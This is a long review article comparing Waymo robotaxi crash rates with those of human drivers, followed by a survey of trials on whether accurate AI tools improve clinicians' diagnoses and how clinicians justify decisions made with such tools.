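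How much safer the cars appear therefore depends on which outcome is measured. A 68 per cent reduction means about a third as many crashes, and a 95 per cent reduction means a twentieth. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), Waymo describes its cars as "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". That fits the figures for serious injuries but not those for crashes in general. Axios reports that inconsistent data adds to public distrust of the technology, and a single number that fits only the most favourable outcome is unlikely to reduce that distrust.

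The human side of the comparison also needs care:

| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does, so the size of the reduction depends largely on the estimate for human drivers. Waymo adjusts that estimate for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and raises it to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report. The second adjustment is reasonable, and the conclusion holds without it, since the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent instead of 82.

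### Do the criticisms change the result?

Crashes of driverless cars look less severe partly because about half of the driverless cars that crash have no passengers to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), an independent preprint on every company's reports, found that someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes it compared, against 66 per cent of the crashes involving human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the apparent difference in severity.

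This matters to passengers because the 81 per cent reduction that IIHS found includes empty cars. If crashes of all Waymo's cars had been as likely to involve an injury as crashes of the occupied cars in Jang's data, the reduction would have been about 70 per cent. This estimate is rough because occupied cars may take different routes at different times and Jang's data include other companies. Empty seats cannot explain why Waymo's cars injured 93 per cent fewer pedestrians than expected.

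Deciding which crashes a person would have reported is partly subjective. Jang had a language model apply written rules to a set of crashes chosen to match the IIHS set, and it classed 26.8 per cent as definitely or possibly reportable. The researchers had arrived at 21.6 per cent for the IIHS set. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its overall reduction would be about 60 per cent instead of 68.

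Both methods rely on descriptions that the companies wrote. In 512 crashes, another part of the report named a police force, but the language model classed 240 of these as not reportable, almost always because the description did not mention the police. The model also tended to follow the company's account of who hit whom. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classed only seven that way. Such errors would make driverless cars look better than they are. However, IIHS notes that people fail to report about half of all crashes, which also makes human drivers look better than they are.

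Insurance claims are a useful check because they do not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. They had 90 per cent fewer than people driving recent models with modern safety equipment, so having newer cars does not fully explain Waymo's advantage. Waymo worked on this research with the insurer Swiss Re, so the findings are not fully independent.

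Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions. These have fallen by 48 per cent, much less than other types. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. Safe driving cannot entirely prevent a car from being hit from behind. Abrupt braking could also cause some of these collisions, though Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact.

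Nobody yet knows whether driverless cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, told The New Republic in *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that finding out would take a billion miles of driving. A rough calculation supports him. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had about three in the distance Waymo had covered by June 2026. Even if Waymo's cars halved the risk, that would be only one or two fewer deaths, which could easily be chance. The figures for serious injuries are encouraging, since Waymo's cars had about three such crashes where the company would have expected 58 from human drivers, but they don't establish whether the cars also cause fewer deaths.

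Which human drivers to use for comparison is also debatable. A report from Impact NYC claims that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than New York's taxis and other for-hire vehicles but more crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Miller (2026) rejects the claim. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers in an area and says no public data allow a reliable comparison with taxis. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi would want that comparison, because professional drivers may be safer than average.

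None of these criticisms seems large enough to reverse the finding that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers on the city streets where the cars have driven, but they do limit how far that finding extends. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that the IIHS study included no motorways, where human drivers have 22 per cent of their police-reported crashes. Waymo's record is also weak evidence about the cars of other companies, which do not publish the mileage needed to check their safety.

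### What can passengers learn from riding?

People are using driverless cars much more than before. Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of January 2025 and 170.7 million by the end of that year. They drove about 100 million more in the first half of 2026. Waymo says its driving largely reflects where customers want to go, so the growth suggests that many people are willing to ride. However, some of the miles are driven empty between passengers, and the figures are little help in understanding people who have decided not to ride.

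Riding may make people more willing to ride again, but they can learn almost nothing from it about the risk of a crash. If a passenger takes 200 trips of five miles each, the chance that none of them involves an injury crash is 99.93 per cent at Waymo's current rate and 99.62 per cent at the human rate. Even at the human rate, she would have to ride about 265,000 miles to expect one injury crash.

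A robotaxi passenger who feels safer after 200 smooth trips is making the same inference as a Level 2 driver who stops watching the road after a trouble-free month. Her conclusion happens to agree with the crash statistics, and she has no duty to intervene, so it does her little harm. But she might be just as confident in a car from a company with a much worse safety record. She can learn from riding whether the car brakes smoothly, finds the right address and stops somewhere convenient. These are good reasons to use a service, but poor evidence that it is safe.

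Safety statistics may also leave out what people want to know about self-driving vehicles. For *Trust in autonomous vehicles*, Raats, Lund and Brodersen (2024) held seven online workshops with 22 people aged 15 to 75 from the outskirts of Gothenburg. Groups of friends, neighbours and classmates looked at a map of their area and discussed how they would use small, shared self-driving vehicles.

The participants talked more about who else would be inside the vehicles than about how well the vehicles would drive. Several worried about being shut in with a drunk or threatening stranger. Teenagers said they sat near the driver on a bus because the driver could help them or throw someone off. Parents wondered whether their children would behave and get out at the right stop. Other participants thought a driverless car might be safer than a bus, since a bus driver could be drunk or fall asleep.

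Participants also relied on other people's experience. "I would trust it more if I knew someone who used the car," one said. People learn hardly more about crashes from a friend's uneventful rides than from their own, but a friend can tell them whether the other passengers were unpleasant or whether anyone came when the vehicle broke down. Participants became more willing to consider the vehicles when they thought of particular uses, such as getting children to football practice or helping older neighbours travel.

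Raats and colleagues conclude that trust depends on human relationships and social circumstances at least as much as on the technology. This is partly because the researchers asked about shared vehicles in the workshops, and people who imagine sharing a small vehicle will naturally think about the other passengers. The participants were also discussing an imaginary service, and they were either participants in an earlier study or local contacts of those participants. Someone riding alone in a robotaxi has fewer of these worries. Still, the study shows that a person can accept that a car drives well and reasonably refuse to put her child in it.

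Many participants wanted to be able to reach a person. They suggested a screen for talking to staff, an emergency stop button, cameras and checks on passengers' identity. Driverless services may already depend on remote staff whom passengers cannot see. Jang found that Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, recorded a remote operator for its driverless cars in its crash reports, whereas Waymo recorded no operator. The reports do not specify whether the remote operator was steering the car or merely available, so they cannot show how much of a driverless car's safety record is due to remote staff. Passengers who trust the car may therefore also be trusting these staff, without knowing how many cars each of them looks after or how quickly they would respond.

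## Do accurate AI tools make clinicians' decisions more accurate?

Clinicians usually decide more accurately with an accurate AI tool than without one, but they often do worse than the tool would alone. They reject some of its correct advice and accept some of its wrong advice. The largest trials with clear gains were in cancer screening, where the tool both gave advice and helped decide how much attention each patient's images received.

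### Doctors who had the right answer within reach

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4, the language model then behind ChatGPT Plus. Both groups could also use their usual references. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases. The cases were adapted from real patients and had never been published, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

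In the trial, doctors' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The estimated benefit was 2 percentage points, with a plausible range from a loss of 4 to a gain of 8, so a modest improvement is still possible. The results suggest that the doctors gained much less from GPT-4 than they could have, given how well it scored alone.

The scores do not measure how often the doctors rejected correct output. The researchers had refined the prompt they used to test GPT-4 alone, while the doctors wrote their own. Sixteen of the 25 doctors in the GPT-4 group used language models less than once a month or never. Some may therefore not have seen the answers that scored 92 per cent. The scoring may also have favoured a model that lists evidence at length over doctors who spent about nine minutes on each case.

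In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, mostly in France. The 53 doctors in the AI group made their own diagnoses, then saw a suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answers. The researchers generated the suggestions in advance, so the doctors didn't have to write prompts. The other 44 doctors worked without AI. Doctors could list three diagnoses per case, and the right one was among them 57.5 per cent of the time in the AI group and 37.2 per cent in the group without AI. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1 per cent.

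In 178 cases, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right. Doctors corrected 85 of these errors (48 per cent), compared with 10 per cent among the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment. In the other 93, doctors saw the correct diagnosis but left it off their lists, even though they could list three diagnoses and keep the one they preferred.

The doctors rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Bentegeac and colleagues report that 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. However, the published percentages imply that these 69 were all the initially correct answers in the AI group, including those where GPT-5 was right. The rate when GPT-5 was wrong was therefore probably higher, though still based on a single changed answer.

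The AI group's first answers were right 25.4 per cent of the time, compared with 37.2 per cent for the doctors who worked without AI. The doctors in the AI group may have made less effort because they knew that a suggestion was coming, or the groups may have differed by chance. Either way, the AI group's final lead of about 20 percentage points over the other group is a better estimate of the benefit than the 32-point rise within the AI group.

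*From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial designed in response to Goh and colleagues' result. Its researchers gave clinicians a version of GPT-4 with standing instructions to collaborate on the diagnosis, and tested two ways of working with it. Bentegeac and colleagues quote the scores, which allow a rough comparison:

| Trial | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
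|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% | 47% or 67% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

(The last column is the clinicians' gain with AI, divided by the difference between the AI alone and clinicians without it.)

The scores measure different things, and the nephrology trial had an easier comparison because its control group had no reference sources. Still, the table suggests that the failure in the 2024 trial was partly due to how the doctors used the model. GPT-4 also improved scores in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial in which 92 physicians answered questions about how to manage patients. The control group had only conventional sources.

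### Two errors in combining evidence

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) studied how 227 radiologists combined AI predictions with their own readings of chest X-rays. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but giving them information about the patient that the AI lacked did.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failure to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as statistically independent of their own information. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report the same errors in the paper's August 2026 version.

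The correct way to combine the evidence follows from Bayes' theorem:

odds of disease after the AI's result = odds after her own reading × L

L = P(AI's result | disease, her reading) / P(AI's result | no disease, her reading)

L measures how much the AI's result adds to what the radiologist has already seen. She makes the first error if she acts as though L were closer to 1 than it is. She makes the second if she uses the ratio for patients in general instead of the ratio for patients whose images look like this one to her. The two ratios can differ a lot because she and the AI use the same image. For example, if the shadow of a rib looks like a tumour to her and also triggers the AI's alarm, the alarm adds little new evidence.

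Suppose a radiologist's own reading gives a 40 per cent chance of disease, or odds of 2 to 3, and the AI's alarm is six times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. If the AI's errors are independent of hers, an alarm raises the odds to 12 to 3, or 80 per cent. If she and the AI both tend to misread images of this kind, the alarm might be only twice as common in patients with the disease, and the chance of disease would be 57 per cent. A radiologist who always assumes independence would overestimate it at 80 per cent.

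Now suppose she also gives the alarm too little weight, treating the factor of 6 as about 2.4, its square root. She then answers 62 per cent in both cases, which is nearly right where the AI shares her mistakes and much too low where it does not. Her errors may therefore cancel out for some patients, but she still cannot tell when the alarm is really informative. Telling her to trust the AI more would correct the underweighting but increase the harm from failing to distinguish the two cases.

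*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) compares the same radiologists' data with a new experiment and reports that people gave the AI too little weight in both. The new experiment adds evidence of this error, but the radiologists' data are reused, so they are not an independent test.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, hospitals should give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the physician Eric Topol similarly called for a clear separation of roles in a 2025 editorial, according to the radiological society that published it (RSNA, 2025). Their proposal makes sense only if a hospital can tell in advance which cases the AI handles well. It also gives up the radiologist's knowledge of the patient in cases that go to the AI, and that knowledge is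 what improved decisions in the experiment.

### What happens when the tool is wrong?

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Experience therefore gave some protection, but even the most experienced radiologists misclassified most mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

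These figures compare how the radiologists did with correct and wrong advice, but do not show how they would have done with no advice. They might have misread some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions anyway. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) therefore treats evidence of harm from simulated reading experiments as weaker than evidence of benefit from large trials.

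Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, compared doctors' diagnoses with and without AI advice. Thirteen Spanish family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In some consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the others, it produced suggestions that the doctor could not see. After statistical adjustment, the doctor's three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6 per cent of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3 per cent of those with hidden suggestions.

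The hidden suggestions reveal how often a doctor would have agreed with the assistant by coincidence:

| Doctor's first diagnosis agreed with the assistant | Suggestions hidden | Suggestions visible |
|---|---|---|
| When the assistant was right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| When the assistant was wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

The sign of over-reliance is the difference when the assistant was wrong, which was 17 percentage points after adjustment. This difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 37 points.

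Seeing the assistant's suggestions raised doctors' agreement with it by about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. The doctors therefore seem to have followed it more without getting better at choosing when to follow it. They still benefited overall because it was right in about 62 per cent of consultations.

Wrong suggestions may also have done more direct harm by leading doctors to wrong diagnoses. In consultations where the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis was right in 14 of 47 cases when the suggestions were hidden and 6 of 51 when they were visible. This calculation from the published counts assumes that a doctor and the assistant count as agreeing whenever both are right. The researchers did not plan this comparison, and it does not adjust for differences between the cases, so it is a reason for a larger trial rather than proof of harm.

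The doctors in the trial could not look anything up, which probably makes the assistant seem more useful than it would be in a clinic. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant, although the adjudicators did not know which consultations had used it and the team published its data.

### Doctors who saw evidence against the tool

A doctor who follows a wrong suggestion once may lack the information to reject it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors would stop believing an AI that gave wrong suggestions after seeing the results of their decisions.

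In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was meaningless, because in both groups 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it.

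The physicians gave the drug to 89 per cent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56 per cent of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both, the difference between the two recovery rates.

The physicians' own treatment choices made the wrong classification look right. On average, a physician treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and 17 of the others. Because she treated more people in the first group, she would have seen about 19 recoveries there and 14 in the second. To discover the error, she had to compare only the patients she had treated, who recovered equally often in both groups.

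Even that comparison would have been weak evidence for one physician. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to 28 percentage points. A physician who had good reason to trust the classification at the start could therefore reasonably have kept some of that trust. The researchers had not told the physicians whether anyone had validated the AI, and acknowledge that deferring to it may have been sensible for an unfamiliar disease.

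The physicians' judgements in the second experiment are harder to justify. Another 118 physicians used a drug that had no effect, as 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78 per cent of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37 per cent of the others, and rated its effectiveness at about 68 and 47 out of 100 respectively. On average they had seen about 35 patients with the drug and 25 without it, which was enough evidence to make an effect as large as they reported very unlikely. Some may have thought they were being asked how many treated patients recovered, which would explain ratings near 70 but not the difference between the two groups.

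Only the first 105 physicians rated the AI's reliability, giving it an average of 3.65 on a scale from 1 to 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Those who rated it higher did not follow its labels significantly more closely. Doctors can evidently act on a tool's labels without strongly believing that it is reliable, perhaps because they have no other information.

### Do less experienced clinicians gain more?

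Less experienced clinicians have more room to improve. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, gave 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital five cases each of rare blood diseases. After making a first diagnosis, the doctors saw a list of ten possible diagnoses from the language model ChatGPT-o1. Less experienced doctors improved significantly, but specialists did not. When the list omitted the right diagnosis, doctors often failed to improve or did worse. The study had only seven doctors at each level of experience, so it could have missed a small benefit to specialists.

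Cusacovich and colleagues likewise found the largest gain, 44 percentage points, on the hardest cases and a loss of about 8 points on the easiest. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast. The researchers classed a case as hard if doctors without the assistant had done badly on it, and each case had on average only three of these unaided attempts. Some cases will have looked hard by chance, and doctors would have done better on them the next time even without help.

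Experts tend to reject a tool's advice more often, but they are not always right to do so. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear before and after seeing an AI recommendation. When the recommendation differed from their first diagnosis, professors of ear medicine accepted it 66 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for senior trainees and 80 per cent for junior ones. When professors rejected it, their final diagnosis was right in only 11 of 26 cases.

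Across all levels of experience, the clinicians corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's recommendations and changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the first diagnosis had agreed with the AI. Some clinicians, like the radiologists in Campagner and colleagues' MRI study, change correct answers when they look again, so it would be wrong to blame the tool for all 46 errors.

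*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found no consistent pattern in whether experts or non-experts gain more from AI assistance. The two groups gained about equally in nine studies, non-experts gained more in six, and experts gained more in two. Job title is only a rough guide to skill, so the clinician's accuracy compared with the tool's on the particular task probably better predicts who will benefit.

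### Screening programmes designed around the tool

In the trials above, doctors received an AI's advice but otherwise worked as before. The Swedish MASAI trial changed how many radiologists read each mammogram in a breast-screening programme. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, and most went to one radiologist, while those with the highest scores went to two. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

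Sánchez summarises the results for 105,934 women:

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The programme found 29 per cent more cancers while radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. Part of this gain did not depend on radiologists accepting the AI's assessment of a particular woman, because the software had already directed more attention to the images with the highest risk scores. The trial compared two whole systems, so it cannot separate the effect of the marks on the images from the effect of reallocating the work.

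Higher sensitivity does not necessarily mean that more women avoid serious illness. The trial counted a cancer as missed if it appeared between screenings, so finding more slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm would raise sensitivity without benefiting anyone. The rate of cancers appearing between screenings is a better measure of benefit. It was slightly lower with AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. The trial provides good evidence that the programme could replace much of its double reading with single reading without missing more cancers.

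Colonoscopy trials also showed gains. Sánchez describes one with 685 patients in which software marked possible growths on the live video. It raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3 to 29.1 per cent. A doctor can check a mark immediately by looking at the spot, but checking a suggested diagnosis of a rare kidney disease takes longer. This may be one reason doctors accept correct suggestions less readily for such diagnoses.

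Sánchez concludes that AI helps clinicians with well-defined detection tasks but not with open-ended diagnosis, but counted only one randomised trial of the latter, by Goh and colleagues. Other trials don't fit this division well. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' trial did not benefit from AI when reading images, while the nephrologists did benefit, although they were making open-ended diagnoses. How the tool fits into clinicians' work seems to matter at least as much as the type of task.

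Clinicians who perform better with an AI tool may also become less skilled at working without it. In one colonoscopy study that Sánchez reviews, doctors' unassisted detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after they began using AI routinely. The study only compared rates before and after, so other changes during that time may have contributed to the fall.

### How far do written cases carry over to practice?

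Most of the diagnosis trials used vignettes, which are written case summaries. A clinician has already selected and organised the facts in a vignette, and there is usually one right answer. Both features help a language model. In a clinic, somebody must first ask the right questions and notice the relevant signs, and the doctor may learn things from the patient that never reach the tool. A model's lead over doctors on vignettes therefore probably overstates its lead in practice, and a doctor who rejects its advice in a clinic may have better reasons than one who rejects it in a trial.

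A review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models, cited by Bentegeac and colleagues, supports this caution. The models outperformed people in only 33 per cent of direct comparisons, and did so less often as the tasks became more realistic. Many of these studies probably tested older models, so the percentage may understate how well current models perform, but the effect of realism is harder to dismiss.

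Vignette studies can also miss over-reliance, because a participant uses a tool for an hour and knows that researchers are watching, whereas a clinician may use it for years while short of time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists at an American health system as it introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the software's positive findings in the first year and 12 per cent by the second.

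The radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it so carefully. The study compares the software's output with the radiologists' reports, so the fall in disagreement doesn't show which was right. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same, but those depend on many things besides the software.

The radiologists agreed with 97 per cent of the software's negative findings and 84 per cent of its positive ones, but this difference does not necessarily show a bias against positive findings. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite an average sensitivity of 88 per cent and specificity of 86 per cent for software of this kind. If 15 per cent of scans showed a clot, such software would be right in about 98 per cent of its negative findings and only 53 per cent of its positive ones. If the radiologists' software performed at that level, agreeing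 with 84 per cent of its positive findings would be too trusting. But the health system's software may have been much better than average, and without knowing its precision, nobody can say whether the radiologists relied on it appropriately.

Some clinicians rejected half of the software's positive findings, while others rejected almost none. Unless the two groups were reading very different scans, it is very unlikely that both were relying on the software appropriately. An average rate of agreement does not show this.

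Clinicians have also under-relied on AI tools in clinical deployments. Jackson and colleagues cite two deployments in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their own judgement, so the tools did not change patients' outcomes. Fieldwork in hospitals offers some explanations for such rejections that vignette experiments cannot, because participants in an experiment do not have to defend their diagnoses to anyone.

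### What does trust predict?

Jackson and colleagues report that in ten of eleven studies, clinicians' attitudes towards AI predicted whether they accepted its recommendations. Only about four of these studies measured trust in AI or technology. The others measured related attitudes, such as clinicians' confidence in their own ability or preference for human advice. None of the eleven tested whether these attitudes affected the accuracy of decisions.

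Wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies. Jackson and colleagues conclude that clinicians often cannot reliably distinguish correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Clinicians tended to find wrong advice less useful than correct advice and to follow it less often. This suggests some ability to recognise wrong advice, but clinicians can also agree with it less because they often already know the right answer. Explanations of the AI's reasoning sometimes increased clinicians' acceptance of both correct and incorrect recommendations.

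The studies provide better evidence that this problem exists than of how large it is in hospitals. Only two of the 45 took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled. Just five measured clinicians' attitudes, actions and performance together, and researchers would need all three to trace how trust affects reliance and how reliance affects accuracy.

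More trust would probably have helped the doctors in the nephrology trial, as it would have helped Küper and colleagues' dermatologists. GPT-5 was right and the doctor wrong in 178 cases, while the doctor was right and GPT-5 wrong in at most 69. On the easiest cases in the simulated consultations, doctors did better without the assistant, and more trust would probably have made their decisions worse.

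## How do clinicians use a tool when they must answer for the decision?

A doctor in a hospital may have to explain her decision to a colleague, and other staff will act on what she writes in the patient's record, whereas most diagnostic trials only require her to give an answer. She needs a reason she can give in her own name, and "the software marked it" is seldom enough. Researchers observing clinicians at work have found that they spend much of their time giving such reasons, and that a tool can make this easier or harder.

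### Formal, situated and natural accounts

In *Holding AI to Account*, Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022) draw on their fieldwork in breast cancer care. They argue that research on trustworthy AI concentrates on a single user and a single system, and overlooks the user's need to justify herself to the organisation she works for. They use "account" to mean an explanation of what someone did, and distinguish between formal, situated and natural accounts.

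A formal account, such as minutes or a written report, makes sense outside the situation it describes. People who were not present can use it, but it cannot adapt to a particular reader's question.

A situated account is an explanation suited to a particular listener and moment. A doctor may give one because somebody asks, because she expects a misunderstanding, or as a commentary while she works. She will explain the same shadow on an X-ray differently to a radiologist and to a nurse, and if the nurse looks puzzled, she can explain it another way.

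Colleagues usually don't ask a clinician to explain her actions, because they can see what she is doing and why. Procter and colleagues call this natural accountability. For example, a radiologist who uses a magnifying glass on a mammogram does not have to explain herself to another radiologist. Natural accountability depends on shared training, which Procter and colleagues also see as the basis of trust between colleagues, who assume that they know the same things and work by the same rules.

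Formal and situated accounts overlap in practice. In the British breast-screening programme that Procter and colleagues describe, two radiologists read each mammogram. The first recorded on a form whether to recall the woman for further tests and added a comment, which could be as short as "new". The second read the comment and added her own. The form is a formal account, since anyone who later questions the decision can consult it, but it is also a situated one, because the first radiologist wrote it for a colleague who could understand a one-word remark.

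| Account | Example from breast screening | What an AI tool might supply |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | The completed report form | Its accuracy, overall and for different kinds of feature |
| Situated | An explanation of one feature to a colleague | Reasons for its output in this case, or similar past cases |
| Natural | Comparing two views of the same breast, which no radiologist would question | Probably very little |

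(The last column summarises proposals by Procter and colleagues.)

### Answering to an organisation

Organisational accountability means that a clinician's actions must make sense not only to her colleagues but also as proper work in the organisation that employs her. Procter and colleagues take the idea partly from a study of a Californian psychiatric clinic in the 1950s by the sociologists Harold Garfinkel and Egon Bittner, who found that most of the clinic's files lacked seemingly important information. The files were poor statistical records, but the staff could use them perfectly well because they knew the patients, one another and how the clinic worked.

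The second radiologist to read a breast-screening form needs only a word or two, but if someone questions the decision later, the readers may also include the clinic's managers, the national screening programme, professional bodies, lawyers and the patient. A radiologist who followed a tool would have to satisfy all of them. Procter and colleagues therefore distinguish clinical AI from software that recommends products to shoppers. A shopper can buy something because a website suggested it and never have to defend the choice, but a clinician has to make the tool's output part of her own explanation.

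The researchers saw the most explaining in meetings where a breast cancer team decided on treatment. The clinician responsible for a patient gave a short history, the radiologist described the images on a shared screen, and the pathologist summarised the biopsy. The clinician then proposed the next step, sometimes after discussion, and wrote the decision on a form. Anyone with relevant knowledge could add to what others said, and a surprising result could start a debate.

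These teams already used a formula, the Nottingham Prognostic Index, which combines facts about a tumour, such as its size and grade, into a score that helps to predict how the patient will do. The score could affect the choice of treatment, so clinicians evidently do not object to numbers as reasons. Because team members had just heard the pathologist and radiologist describe the tumour, they could see roughly where the score came from and argue about its inputs.

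### Why a mark on an image is not yet a reason

Procter and colleagues' third case is a prototype meant to replace the first of the two radiologists. It marked suspicious areas on mammograms and gave no explanation.

A radiologist judges tiny deposits of calcium, which can be a sign of cancer, by their size, shape, number and distribution. Harmless deposits are usually larger and coarser, and often round with smooth edges. Specks of dust or talcum powder can also look like calcium. The features she uses to reach a decision also help her defend it. For example, she can explain that she is worried because the deposits are small, irregular and clustered.

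The prototype supplied only a location. Procter and colleagues describe this as half of a pair, an assertion without its explanation, and the radiologists had to provide the explanation. One dismissed a row of marks because they were "all on innocent things". Another thought a mark was an artefact, a flaw in the image, and had noticed that the computer often made this mistake along the edge of the film. The first radiologist's form would have listed only features worth discussing. The software also marked other features, and the user had the extra work of explaining them away.

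A saliency map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced a tool's output, might not solve the problem. Procter and colleagues consider it a natural fit for medical images, though they did not test one. If the map highlights a cluster of specks, the radiologist learns that this area influenced the output, but not whether the shape of the specks mattered or whether dust would have had the same effect. The map is more useful when it highlights something irrelevant, such as the edge of the film, because any colleague would accept that as a reason to reject the output. It may therefore help her more when she needs to justify overriding the tool than when she follows it.

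An accuracy figure has a different weakness, in that it is the same for every patient. If a radiologist tells a team meeting that a lesion looks malignant and the pathologist replies that the biopsy found nothing, knowing that the software is 90 per cent accurate doesn't help them decide whether the needle missed the tumour. Procter and colleagues suggest reporting accuracy separately for different types of feature and regions of the breast. That would be closer to how radiologists reason, and the radiologist could at least say how often the tool had been right about similar lesions.

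The radiologist who recognised the edge-of-film mistake had begun to collect such information from memory. Procter and colleagues call this knowledge of a tool's habits its "biography", and warn that it is likely to be partial and inaccurate. By a rough calculation, if 2 per cent of all the tool's marks are on real cancers and edge marks are no worse than the rest, a radiologist would still have an 82 per cent chance of finding that her first ten edge marks were all false. She would have to see about 150 false ones in a row before chance became an unlikely explanation. The radiologist who dismissed the edge-of-film mark had a better reason, because she could see an artefact.

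Procter and colleagues therefore propose that hospitals keep the biography as a shared, searchable record of the tool's past outputs, the eventual diagnoses and what staff did in each case. A radiologist could look up earlier cases resembling the one in front of her. If there were none, she would have reason to trust the output less. The researchers concede that checking and auditing AI tools may use up some of the time the tools save.

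### Would a more accurate tool need an explanation?

The prototype did not improve results in real-world use, and the screening programme never adopted it. Procter and colleagues attribute this partly to the prototype's lack of explanations. But it also marked a great many harmless features, which alone might have caused it to fail. The researchers did not compare versions with and without explanations, so their fieldwork cannot separate the two causes.

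They anticipate the objection that a more accurate tool would not need explanations, and give three answers. The first is that a tool's accuracy varies by lesion type, by setting and over time, and that staff will struggle to notice this without explanations. This is the weakest of the three, because a hospital can detect a decline in accuracy by comparing the tool's outputs with later diagnoses, which requires follow-up data but not explanations.

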